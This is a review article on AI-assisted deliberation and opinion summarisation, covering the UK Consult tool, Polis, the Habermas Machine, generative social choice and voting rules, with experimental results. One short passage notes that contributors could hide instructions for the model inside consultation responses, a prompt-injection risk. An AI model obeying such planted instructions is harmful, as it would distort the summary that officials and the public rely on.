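# AI-assisted deliberation and collective opinion summarisation: evidence on quality, bias and legitimacy

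## What these systems do and what there is to judge

AI-assisted deliberation is the use of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help a group of people discuss a public question and work out what they can agree on. A related practice, collective opinion summarisation, uses a model to condense what hundreds or thousands of people wrote about a question into something short enough for a minister or a council to read. Both are already used outside research settings. Civil servants use such a system on live consultations, residents of Washington DC have used one to discuss AI in schools, and Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used one during a war.

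Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and consider those of others before making a collective decision. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) adds a condition that matters for legitimacy, which is that the group seeks a decision it can justify to the people bound by it. Unlike an opinion poll, which records views as they stand, deliberation first gives people a reason and some time to change them.

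### Why deliberation is hard to scale

The best-known format is the citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to mirror the population, which learns about a public question, discusses it and makes recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit institute that promotes assemblies, cites an OECD count of 733 assemblies and similar processes between 1986 and October 2023. A local assembly typically has 25 to 40 members, according to DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, and the national ones in Ireland and France had 100 to 185. Members should meet for at least four full days, and many national assemblies have run for 15 to 25.

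Most of an assembly's budget goes on people and rooms. *Frequently asked questions*, from Involve, a British charity that runs assemblies, gives an indicative budget for about 50 people and 32 hours of work, with items totalling £66,000 to £107,500. Some of that is a one-off cost, such as designing the sessions, but the costs of participants, venue and facilitators grow with the size of the group and come to roughly £950 to £1,500 a head. At that rate, an assembly of 100,000 residents on a single question would cost about £95 million to £150 million.

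Public consultations have the opposite problem, because anyone can respond and officials struggle to read everything that arrives. The British government runs about 500 consultations a year, and its *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) estimates that analysing them takes around 75,000 days and £20 million annually. That averages 150 days each, but the load is uneven, since some consultations draw tens or hundreds of thousands of responses. Reading 100,000 responses at one minute each would take one official more than 200 working days, before any analysis was written. There is no standard process for this work, according to DSIT's *Consult* (an official record from Britain's science and technology department), and departments often hand it to contractors. DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that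 the bill for one consultation can reach £100,000. Councils face a similar backlog when they consult on local plans. In MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), England's housing ministry describes how much time planning officers spend grouping and summarising responses before they can start deeper analysis.

Reading comments faster would not turn a consultation into deliberation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that people who comment on a proposed regulation mostly state their own views without engaging with anyone else's. They describe the usual choice as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many".

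James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised Deliberative Polling (a random sample answers a survey before and after discussing an issue), describes the underlying problem as a trilemma. Reformers want political equality, so that everyone's view counts the same. They want mass participation, so that the people who will live with a policy have had a part in it. And they want deliberation. Familiar institutions manage two of these at the expense of the third:

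- A citizens' assembly gives everyone an equal chance of selection and gives its members time to think, but it leaves out nearly the whole population.
- A referendum is open to all and counts each vote equally. But one vote among millions gives a voter little reason to study the question.
- Open public meetings could in principle combine wide participation with real discussion. The people who turn up are the ones with time, confidence and strong feelings, so equality suffers.

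A written consultation arguably does worse than any of these, because its contributors select themselves and never have to answer one another.

Fishkin's own solution to the trilemma, proposed with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman in 2004, is a "Deliberation Day" on which the whole country would meet in small groups shortly before an election. Fishkin and colleagues concede in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (2025) that doing this face to face would be a massive undertaking, so they turned to software that can run any number of small groups at once. Enríquez and colleagues similarly argue that a language model can take over work that now needs trained staff, so that each additional participant requires some computing time but very little human labour. How much this eases the trilemma depends on which part of the work the model does.

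### Four jobs for a language model

The simplest task is summarising contributions. Consult, a UK government tool built for this, was first used live on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation had six open questions and received over 2,000 responses. The model proposed a list of themes from the answers to each question, officials checked and refined the list, and the model then sorted the responses under the refined themes. Because this was a first trial, officials also read every response. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

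A model can also draft group statements, which are texts written for a group to endorse as its common ground. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that ran from April to July 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. An algorithm selected the answers that had support on both sides. A GPT-4 model, instructed to keep the participants' own words and phrases, then merged these into a short set of statements. Human experts reviewed the drafts before the participants took a final vote. Much of the research on drafting group statements concerns AI mediators, which work from each member's views, usually without the members talking to each other. The best known is the Habermas Machine of 2024.

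Facilitating a discussion is a different job because its main product is the conversation, not a text. Residents of Washington, DC, used a platform called deliberation.io to discuss AI in education. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), each person first considers the topic alone, then talks to an AI agent that prompts reflection. They then see the distribution of other users' opinions and join a discussion for which the agent writes follow-up questions. The same system can also draft text. *Beyond Moderation*, a paper on the method, reports that between rounds the model drafts consensus statements for a vote and proposes what to discuss next.

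Facilitation can be far more restrained than that. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which more than 30,000 people had used by December 2025, has no chatbot taking part in the discussion. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, explain that it runs a speaking queue, displays arguments that the organisers have vetted, and privately nudges quiet members to speak, sometimes suggesting an argument that the group has neglected. At the other extreme, a model might coach people one at a time before they meet. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that this could help those who find it hard to put their views into words. The danger is that the coach leads them to a conclusion that somebody else picked.

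In all of these cases people still have to turn up, read and write, so Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) argue in *Habermolt* that human attention remains the limit. Their platform gives the model a fourth job, speaking for absent participants. Each user gets an AI agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views and then joins deliberations on its own, including ones the user may not know about. The agent writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the candidate statements. A social choice rule, such as a voting rule, then combines the agents' rankings to pick a winner. Users can edit or withdraw what their agent wrote, and a weekly email shows them the action that a second model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. The experiment is small, with 159 agents and 140 deliberations by May 2026. It also introduces a new kind of error, because an agent that misreads its user puts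 a false opinion into the discussion under that person's name, rather than distorting the group's text as a mediator would.

### A report of a split and a text that everyone can sign

People often use "summary" for the output of both of the first two jobs, and a good deal of confusion follows. Take five neighbours who discuss whether to close their high street to cars. Three are in favour, because they want cleaner air and a safer crossing for children. Two are against. One of them keeps a shop that depends on morning deliveries, and the other drives his mother, who cannot walk far, to the chemist. A faithful summary might read:

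> Three of the five want the street closed to cars, for cleaner air and safer crossings. Two oppose the closure, one because her shop needs morning deliveries and the other because his mother cannot walk far.

A group statement might read:

> We want a high street with cleaner air and safer crossings. Any change to traffic must let shops receive deliveries and let people who cannot walk far reach the chemist.

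All five can sign the second text, but a councillor who took it for a report would be misinformed, because it omits how many of them would close the street, which is the one thing the council wanted to know. All five can confirm that the first text is accurate, but it doesn't commit them to anything. Low and colleagues draw a similar contrast between Polis, a platform that maps where participants disagree, and their own aim of producing a single position that a group can act on.

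Suppose the model adds a sentence proposing to close the street only between eleven and four, which none of the five members had suggested. That sentence would be a fabrication in a summary, but in a group statement it may be the most useful one, and the members can accept or reject it.

The two texts therefore need different tests. A summary should be checked for faithfulness, meaning that every claim in it is supported by what people contributed. A group statement should be judged mainly by the group's members, usually by measuring endorsement, or how strongly participants say they agree with it. Swapping the tests gives misleading results. An accurate summary of an unpopular view will score badly if readers rate how much they agree with it, and a faithfulness check would reject the eleven-to-four compromise. Some texts do a bit of both and need both tests, such as a group statement that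 opens by acknowledging that the members disagree about closure.

### Quality, bias and legitimacy

Quality is how well a text does its job. A summary should be clear and faithful. Members should endorse a group statement, and it should still have enough content to act on. Evaluators can ask people to rate these texts or use a model judge, a language model that scores them in place of human raters.

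A text is biased if it serves some people better than others. Representativeness, in this literature, is how far a summary captures one person's opinion. Assembly organisers use the word differently, calling a group representative when it mirrors the population, and a summary can still leave out the views of a third of a perfectly sampled assembly. A minority opinion is a view that few contributors hold. Researchers identify it by the side a person takes, by asking people whether they feel outnumbered, or by how rare the content of a response is, and these methods pick out different people. For example, if only one of the three supporters on the high street mentions noise, she belongs to the majority by stance and to a minority by content. Partisan slant is a systematic tilt of the text towards one political side, relative to the contributions behind it, so a summary of mostly left-wing letters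 should sound left-wing.

Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that no summary is neutral, because compressing thousands of comments always determines which of them an institution sees. Average ratings can hide what a summary leaves out. For example, the five neighbours might score two group statements from 1 to 7. One statement omits the concern of the man with the elderly mother and gets 7, 7, 7, 6 and, from him, 2. The other includes his concern but is less crisp, and gets 6, 6, 6, 5 and 6. Both average 5.8, so a team that looked only at mean endorsement would judge them equally good and could not tell that one had left out a dissenter's concern.

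Legitimacy depends on the process as much as the text. Suppose the council receives the accurate summary above but had already signed the building contract a month earlier. Or suppose nobody told the neighbours that a model would read their letters, and they had no way to correct a mistake. The neighbours might agree with every sentence of the summary and still reject the exercise. Critics cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* similarly worry that an AI mediator built to maximise agreement turns deliberation into the manufacture of a product. A process that everyone regards as fair can also produce a vague or one-sided text. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) recommends evaluating a group's decisions, its members' interactions and their own perceptions separately.

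Legitimacy has two senses. Perceived legitimacy is whether people believe that a process is fair and that its result deserves acceptance, which a survey can measure. A demanding version is losers' consent, where people who wanted a different decision still accept it as fair. After a closure on the high street, a council learns more from the shopkeeper's verdict than from those of the three who got their way. Normative legitimacy is whether the process in fact gives people good reason to accept its result, whatever they believe. A process can have perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy. If the neighbours are content only because they assume that an official read every letter, and no official did, a survey will show that they are satisfied, but their reason for accepting the result will be false.

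## How many opinions are turned into one text

A summary or group statement can go wrong in different ways depending on how the system produced it from many opinions. The simplest systems put every contribution into a single prompt. Others sort the contributions before summarising them, or draft many candidate texts and simulate a vote on them. A more recent approach replaces the single text with a short list of statements, chosen so that every large enough group supports at least one of them.

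### One prompt with everything in it

An official with a few hundred responses can paste them all into a chatbot and ask for a summary. This takes minutes, needs no training data and requires nothing more from the contributors. For a long time the obstacle was the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, could fit only a handful of written opinions into their prompt, which is partly why they worked with groups of four or five. The largest windows then grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2024, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*. A big consultation may still be too long, since 100,000 responses of 65 words each come to 6.5 million words.

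A model may not use every response, even when they all fit in its input. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summary quality varies with the number of opinions and the topic.

A single prompt is a strong baseline. For a revised version of *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues asked 100 US residents about abortion policy in August 2024. They gave all the free-text answers to GPT-4o and asked it for five representative statements. They then recruited 100 new people and matched each of them to one statement, with 20 people per statement. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated how well their statement captured their view at 5.15 on average. The far more elaborate method they were testing averaged 5.31.

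In a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) asked GPT-4o to represent 80 patients' reviews of an obesity drug in 160 words. The statements it wrote from the reviews scored 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 6, while those it wrote from the topic alone scored 3.15. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and the contributions did help on three other datasets. But a model can evidently write a plausible account of public opinion from its training data alone, and a reader couldn't tell from the text that it had done so. Anyone using this design should run the prompt once without the contributions and see how much the output changes.

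There are also no intermediate steps to inspect, so if a summary of the high street letters omits the shopkeeper's deliveries, nobody can tell whether the model missed her letter or gave it too little weight. Because everyone's text goes into one prompt, a contributor can hide an instruction to the model inside a response. Boehmer and colleagues list this attack, called prompt injection, among the risks of putting users' comments directly into a model.

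### Sorting before summarising

Sorting responses by theme, as the UK government's Consult does, lets officials count and reread the responses behind each part of a summary. But a single theme can include opposing positions. A resident who wants fewer delivery vans and a shopkeeper who depends on them both belong under "deliveries", so the summary of that theme still has to report the disagreement.

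Polis, a platform from the Computational Democracy Project, groups people by how they vote. Participants write short comments, which the platform shows in random order to other participants to vote on. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) explains that Polis analyses only this table. It uses methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which votes differ most, and then clusters people who are close together along those directions. Because the method ignores the wording of the comments, it works in any language.

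Breaking down support by cluster shows whether a comment is popular across groups or mainly within one. Suppose 70 participants fall into one cluster and 30 into another. One comment has the support of 65 people in the large cluster and 5 in the small one, or 70% overall. Another has the support of 42 and 24, or 66% overall. The first has more support overall, but five-sixths of the small cluster don't support it, while the second has majority support in both clusters.

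Some Polis conversations have drawn tens of thousands of participants, thousands of comments and millions of votes, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). That is too much to read even after clustering, so researchers have turned to language models. In 2023 Small and colleagues at the Computational Democracy Project, working with Anthropic, tried Claude on tasks including finding topics, summarising conversations and drafting text to help human facilitators. To summarise how each opinion group voted, a model has to process comments and vote counts together, so a long context window allowed richer summaries. The work was exploratory, and Fish and colleagues note that it included no specific algorithm for summarising and no systematic experiments on summarisation. Remesh and Talk to the City, two other tools for making sense of mass input, have since added topic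 modelling and summaries. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) reports that Dutch ministries and provinces have been piloting their own version of Polis.

With vote clusters, an official can check a sentence such as "both groups support a safer crossing" against the numbers. But relying on votes also creates weaknesses. Votes on separate comments carry little of people's reasoning, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out. When there are thousands of comments, nobody votes on more than a fraction, so the clusters are based on a table that is mostly blank. Someone who sides with one camp on air quality and the other on access must still be placed in one cluster. And a compromise can't win support unless a participant happens to write it. Konya and colleagues addressed this last problem in their Israeli-Palestinian process by having a model merge answers that already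 had support on both sides.

### Drafting many candidates and simulating an election

An AI mediator can write a compromise that no participant thought of, but it can write thousands of others too, and something has to choose between them. The Habermas Machine, which DeepMind researchers built and which participants preferred to human mediators in a 2024 experiment, chooses by simulating an election. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a round of about 15 minutes:

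1. Each member of a group of about five spends five minutes writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words, in private.
2. A generative model, which receives all the opinions, drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A personalised reward model takes one member's opinion and one candidate at a time and predicts how much that member would like it. The system turns each member's scores into a ranking of the 16.
4. A social choice rule combines the rankings and returns a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several winners.
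5. The members rank these themselves and write critiques of the one that comes top. The system then drafts revised statements in the same way, using the critiques, and the members vote again.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The generative model has 70 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned it on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. In the predecessor system, Bakker and colleagues filtered the training statements by quality rather than agreement so that the drafts would still take a variety of positions.

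The reward model is much smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters, and was trained on earlier participants' rankings, split into pairs. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning choices into scores. If a member's scores for two statements are r₁ and r₂, the probability that she prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

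*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, by many of the same researchers, reports that the simulated election was the part of the Habermas Machine most responsible for high endorsement, based on tests that removed parts of the system. In the 2022 results, by contrast, further training on good statements raised participants' agreement by 0.40 in log-odds compared with a prompted model, while choosing the best of 16 drafts added only 0.12. The selection step helped in both studies, but how much of the improvement it accounts for is unsettled.

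Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the text depends on what people wrote by sometimes leaving out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less than the others on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. A generic statement that pleases everybody would not have produced this gap in agreement.

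#### The Schulze method and near-duplicates

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method to combine members' rankings of candidate statements. The method first counts, for each pair of statements, how many members rank one above the other. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins, but sometimes no statement does. Suppose seven members rank three statements. Three prefer X to Y to Z, two prefer Y to Z to X, and two prefer Z to X to Y. Then X beats Y by 5 to 2, Y beats Z by 5 to 2, and Z beats X by 4 to 3, so no statement beats both of the others.

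Schulze's solution compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes behind its weakest victory. X's chain to Z, through Y, has a strength of 5, while Z's direct victory over X has a strength of 4. X's chain to Y also has a strength of 5, while Y can reach X only through Z, with a strength of 4. X has the stronger chain against both rivals, so X wins.

The Schulze method also keeps near-duplicate candidates from splitting the vote. This matters when a language model writes the candidates, because sixteen drafts from the same opinions will include near-duplicates. Suppose three of five members prefer statement P to statement Q, and the model has written P in three slightly different wordings. If the system counted only first choices, each wording could get one vote and Q would win with two. Under Schulze, every wording of P beats Q by 3 to 2, so one of them wins. This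 property is called independence of clones. Clones are candidates so alike that no voter ranks anything else between them, and adding or removing one doesn't change whether the winner comes from that set. The method doesn't make the drafts more varied, however, so if all 16 are wordings of P, members can choose only between those wordings.

#### Newer versions with general-purpose models

Chinchilla is old, and a team could now build the same system by prompting a current model. In 2024, however, Tessler and colleagues found that their small specialised model outperformed a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is probably because they had trained theirs on exactly this kind of human preference. Models have improved a lot since then, so a team starting today would have to repeat the comparison.

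Recent systems tend to prompt a general model and give it more information than a short paragraph. For *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) interviewed 90 Americans by voice, and GPT-4.1 uses each transcript to predict how much that person would support a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Agora is a tool for teaching students to find consensus, but its prediction step is the same as a mediator's. The predictions matched people's stated positions 82% of the time. The test covered only the two proposals that the interviewees had already voted on, and accuracy could be lower for the new proposals that users write. Low and colleagues go further and let each user's agent submit the ranking.

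### When the average and the worst-off member disagree

Even with perfect predictions, the system needs a rule for combining them. In the example of the five neighbours, statement A calls for closing the high street to cars, with permits for deliveries. Statement B asks for cleaner air, safer crossings and protected access. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three supporters of closure each give A 0.9 and B 0.7. The two opponents each give A 0.3 and B 0.55.

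| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.66 | 0.64 | A |
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 2 votes | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.64 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.55 | B |

With two candidates the Schulze method amounts to a majority vote, so it also picks A.

Three of these rules belong to one family, which Bakker and colleagues take from welfare economics. If uᵢ is the score of member i and there are n members, the group's welfare is

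W = ( (1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

where α is the degree of aversion to inequality. At α = 0 this is the plain average, which economists call utilitarian. At α = 1, where the formula itself breaks down, its limit is the geometric mean, also called the Bernoulli-Nash rule. As α grows without limit only the lowest score counts, a rule that takes its name from the philosopher John Rawls. In the high street example the winner switches from A to B at an α of about 0.28, so it takes only a mild dislike of inequality to change the result.

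Bakker and colleagues compared statements chosen under the different rules and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one. They suggest that the utilitarian version was already catering to both majorities and minorities. Another possible explanation is that the 16 drafts often lacked the variety needed for the rules to produce different winners, which requires one draft with a higher predicted average rating and another with a higher predicted lowest rating. A team can easily test this by running several rules on the same predictions and recording how often the winner changes.

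The Habermas Machine dropped welfare functions in favour of rankings. Averaging assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* calls questionable, and it rewards exaggeration. If the two opponents of closure conveyed that A was worth 0 to them instead of 0.3, its average would fall to 0.54 and B would win. The same exaggeration would not change a ranking. But a ranking also discards honest information about intensity. It treats a member who can barely tell the statements apart the same as one who finds A intolerable, which is a real drawback for an organiser worried about losers' consent.

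### A slate with a guarantee

On some questions, a statement that everyone could endorse would have almost no content. For these questions, Fish and colleagues propose a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. Each statement represents an equal share of the population. They call the approach generative social choice because it applies voting theory to candidate statements that a model generates.

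Their standard for a good slate is balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, it must be possible to match people to statements in groups of n/k (rounded up or down) so that no set of people, possible statement and rating level θ meet all of these conditions:

- the set contains at least n/k people;
- everyone in the set would rate that statement at θ or higher;
- everyone in the set rates the statement matched to them below θ.

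For 100 people and five statements, this means that no group of 20 could find another statement, even one nobody has written, that would lift all of them past a level that none of them now reaches. The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because one member reaching that level is enough to satisfy it, and it does not cover groups of fewer than 20.

The word "balanced" means that each view gets space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. In an example from Boehmer and colleagues, nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, so the first view gets nine-tenths of the space. Older versions of the standard would allow a slate with one statement for each view, which would give readers the impression of an even split.

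#### How the procedure works

The procedure uses two kinds of query. One returns the rating a given person would give a given statement. The other returns the statement whose 20th-highest rating, among the people not yet matched, is as high as possible. The procedure adds that statement to the slate, matches it to the 20 people who rate it highest, removes those people from the pool, and repeats until everyone has a statement.

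The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 20 people could all have had a statement they rated at θ or above, but each ended up with one they rated lower. When the procedure removed the first of them, all 20 were still available, so there was a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least θ, and the procedure picked one at least that good. The person it removed was among the 20 who rated the chosen statement highest and so rated it at θ or above, which contradicts the assumption.

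All this assumes that the model answers both questions perfectly. GPT-4o struggled to write the best possible statement because it was poor at finding people who could agree with one another. Fish and colleagues therefore used software to group the participants first, asked the model for a draft for each group, and kept the draft with the best predicted ratings. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

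Some calls to the model must also cover nearly as many people as a whole group contains, at least 16 out of 100 in the five-statement case, or no procedure can guarantee representation. If each call covers at most an eighth of the population, a procedure may need a huge number of calls. For 2,000 people and ten statements, the lower bound is over three million. These results rely on contrived populations, in which every small group has a statement that it likes and nobody else does. If opinions have more structure than that, Fish and colleagues show that random samples are enough to give the guarantee with high probability, and that the necessary sample size doesn't grow with the population. It does grow with the fourth power of the number of statements, so long slates still need large samples.

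#### What is left when the model makes mistakes

Boehmer and colleagues worked out how the guarantee weakens when the answers are imperfect. Suppose no predicted rating is off by more than one point, and the model always finds a statement with at least 80% of the support the best one would get. The guarantee then covers a group only if it is 25% larger than its fair share, and only against statements that leave all its members more than two points short. They also proved that no procedure can reduce this two-point margin.

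The theorem requires a limit on the largest error, but the 0.93 above is an average. On a scale from 0 to 6, the theorem guarantees nothing if errors can reach three points. I'd treat it as a good reason to choose this design, but not as proof that any particular slate meets the guarantee.

In the abortion pilot, Fish and colleagues tested their slate and the single-prompt slate by checking each against the statements on the other. The largest group with a complaint had five people for their slate and nine for the single-prompt slate, while a violation would have required 20 people. Their slate therefore did somewhat better, but neither failed the test.

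Boehmer and colleagues found larger gaps with PROSE, their version of the procedure, which needs only free text and a word limit. They compared it with clustering and with single prompts on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table gives the average score on a scale from 1 to 6 and, in brackets, the share of 100 challenger statements that exposed a violation.

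| Method | Contraceptive, even spread of ratings | Contraceptive, uneven ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Clustering, then one statement per cluster | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Single prompt, all contributions | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| Single prompt, topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

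PROSE ranks first on every dataset, and clustering beats the full single prompt on the drug reviews but not in Bowling Green. A separate GPT-4o prompt, rather than any human contributor, rated the statements, and the challenger statements came from PROSE's own discarded drafts. PROSE was also slow, taking 31 to 65 minutes for at most 80 people, and it used up to 25 million tokens (word fragments) of input.

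A slate is useful to a minister who wants to know how opinion divides, but less useful to a group that has to adopt one text. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that doesn't rely on the model. Participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and the organisers adopt the slate only if no participant's statement exposes a violation.

### Where unfairness gets in

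A view can drop out before anyone votes if no draft expresses it. The Habermas Machine rejected exact duplicates but did nothing else to make its drafts varied. In the high street example, if it never drafts statement B, A wins under every rule, including the one that protects the worst-off member. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* argues that the drafts as a set should reflect the spread of opinion in the group, while individual drafts should be free to lean one way or try an unusual compromise. The members' own vote is only a partial safeguard against losing a view, because they rank only the few statements that win the simulated election.

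The predictions can also be worse for some people than for others. The same essay compares a reward model that predicts less accurately for certain members to a confusing ballot paper, which takes votes away from people who struggle with it. Language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. The training data can add to this problem. For example, people over 65 were under-represented among those who trained the Habermas Machine.

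Small errors can change a close result. In the abortion pilot, GPT-4o correctly predicted 87% of the time which of two statements a person preferred. If errors were independent, all five ballots in a group of five would be correct only about half the time. Most mistakes involved statements the person rated almost equally, which limits the damage. But if errors cluster among people who write in a certain way, those people repeatedly lose votes, and average accuracy won't reveal it. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy separately for different kinds of contributor.

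*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests several remedies. The system could work with a range of possible preferences for each member instead of a single best guess, or ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. It could also let members see and correct their predicted rankings. The last remedy seems the most valuable, because only the members know their actual rankings.

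Organisers can inspect and change the voting rule, which makes it the easiest part of the system to hold anyone accountable for. But someone could also try several rules and keep the one whose winner they like, so organisers should choose the rule before seeing any results.

The effect of a rule can build up if the system applies it in stages. To reach 1,000 people, the same essay proposes 100 virtual tables of ten, whose statements the mediator would combine in clusters of ten tables, and then into one text. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over using one enormous prompt. But suppose that 40% of the residents oppose a plan and each table's statement follows its majority. With random seating, opponents would have a majority at only about one table in six, and their view would almost certainly disappear in the next round. A good mediator's statements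 would do more than follow the majority, but how much more should be measured before anyone uses three rounds of them.

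## Does an AI mediator write better group statements than a person?

The largest direct test comes from the Habermas Machine experiments that Tessler and colleagues published in October 2024. Members of small groups in Britain preferred the machine's group statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%, a small advantage. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so the experiments don't show whether the machine would beat a professional.

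The study included 5,734 UK adults, 2,473 of them to provide training data. They considered policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. A session lasted about an hour and covered three questions. Participants rated their position on each question at the start and end. In between, they went through the cycle described earlier, from private opinion to critique and revision. They rated each statement on how much they agreed with it and, separately, on the quality of its argument, regardless of their own view. They never talked to one another, and the researchers told them that an algorithm wrote the statements.

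The researchers ran several versions of this procedure to separate its effects.

| Experiment | Participants | What it tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | The machine's statement against one written by a member of the group |
| Main experiments (three cohorts) | 1,692 in 349 groups | First against revised statements, and positions before and after |
| Critique exclusion | 245 in 50 groups | Revisions made with and without the members' critiques |
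| Opinion exposure | 372 in 75 groups | Reading one another's opinions, with no group statement |
| Virtual assembly | 200 | The full procedure with a representative sample |

### The comparison with human mediators

For this experiment, the researchers formed groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The bonuses could add up to about half of the base pay. On each question, the other members compared the mediator's statement with one from the machine. There was no critique round.

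The machine won 56% of comparisons and the human mediator won 44%. In a statistical model that allows for differences between participants, the machine's chance of winning was 57.5% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 61.4%). The machine also scored higher on endorsement, with an odds ratio of 1.36. If a human mediator's statement had an even chance of getting "agree" or better from a participant, the machine's would have a chance of about 58%. On quality, the odds ratio was 1.54, which would raise an even chance to about 61%.

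The machine's advantage may be partly due to length. Its statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, and longer statements did better on every measure. When Tessler and colleagues controlled for length, the machine's statements still received higher endorsement, but in the article itself they claim this for no other measure. The 56% preference for the machine's statements could therefore partly reflect a liking for longer texts.

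A panel of 155 people who had not been in the groups rated the statements on nine qualities. They judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less like the writer's personal opinion. They saw no difference in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or was polarising. The article's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher, but the detailed results don't support that.

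Running nine tests also raises the chance that at least one result is a fluke. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, only the result for clarity and informativeness would remain significant. The outside ratings therefore firmly establish, at most, that the machine writes more clearly than a briefed amateur.

The machine also took seconds to write a statement, while people took several minutes. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale than on outperforming people. For a council that could never pay for a mediator for every five residents, a machine that only matched human mediators would have been good enough. But no group in these experiments had more than five discussants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that maximising endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

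### What the critiques add

In the three main cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. This could be because people like a text better after they have worked on it, or because they saw it last. The critique exclusion experiment tested this. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine produced some of the revisions without seeing them. Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher, even after controlling for length, so the content of the critiques must have mattered.

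The human comparison had no critique round, so mediators couldn't revise their statements in response to their group's objections. This matters because revised statements won about two-thirds of their comparisons, a wider margin than the machine's over human mediators. The two figures come from different tasks and aren't strictly comparable, but human mediators who had seen the objections might well have closed the machine's lead of 12 percentage points.

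### Agreement within groups

Tessler and colleagues measured division with a group agreement index, the gap between the percentage of members on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts. A rise of eight points is equivalent to one member switching to the majority side in one of every five groups, since each switch adds 40 points to a group's score.

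In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This measure counts a member who slightly agrees the same as one who strongly agrees, so the rise can make the change in opinion look larger than it was.

Participants reported no change in their opinion after 60.3% of rounds, a move towards the group's opinion after 30.1%, and some other change after 4.6%. Yet after two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. Perhaps a good statement sometimes expresses a person's opinion better than what they wrote themselves in five minutes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes surveys in which participants felt, most of the time, that they had influenced the result, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

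The opinion exposure experiment tested whether contact with other people's views could produce the same convergence without an AI-written group statement. After participants read and rated one another's opinions, their agreement index fell by half a point, a change indistinguishable from zero. The difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant, so reading the other side's opinions was evidently not enough.

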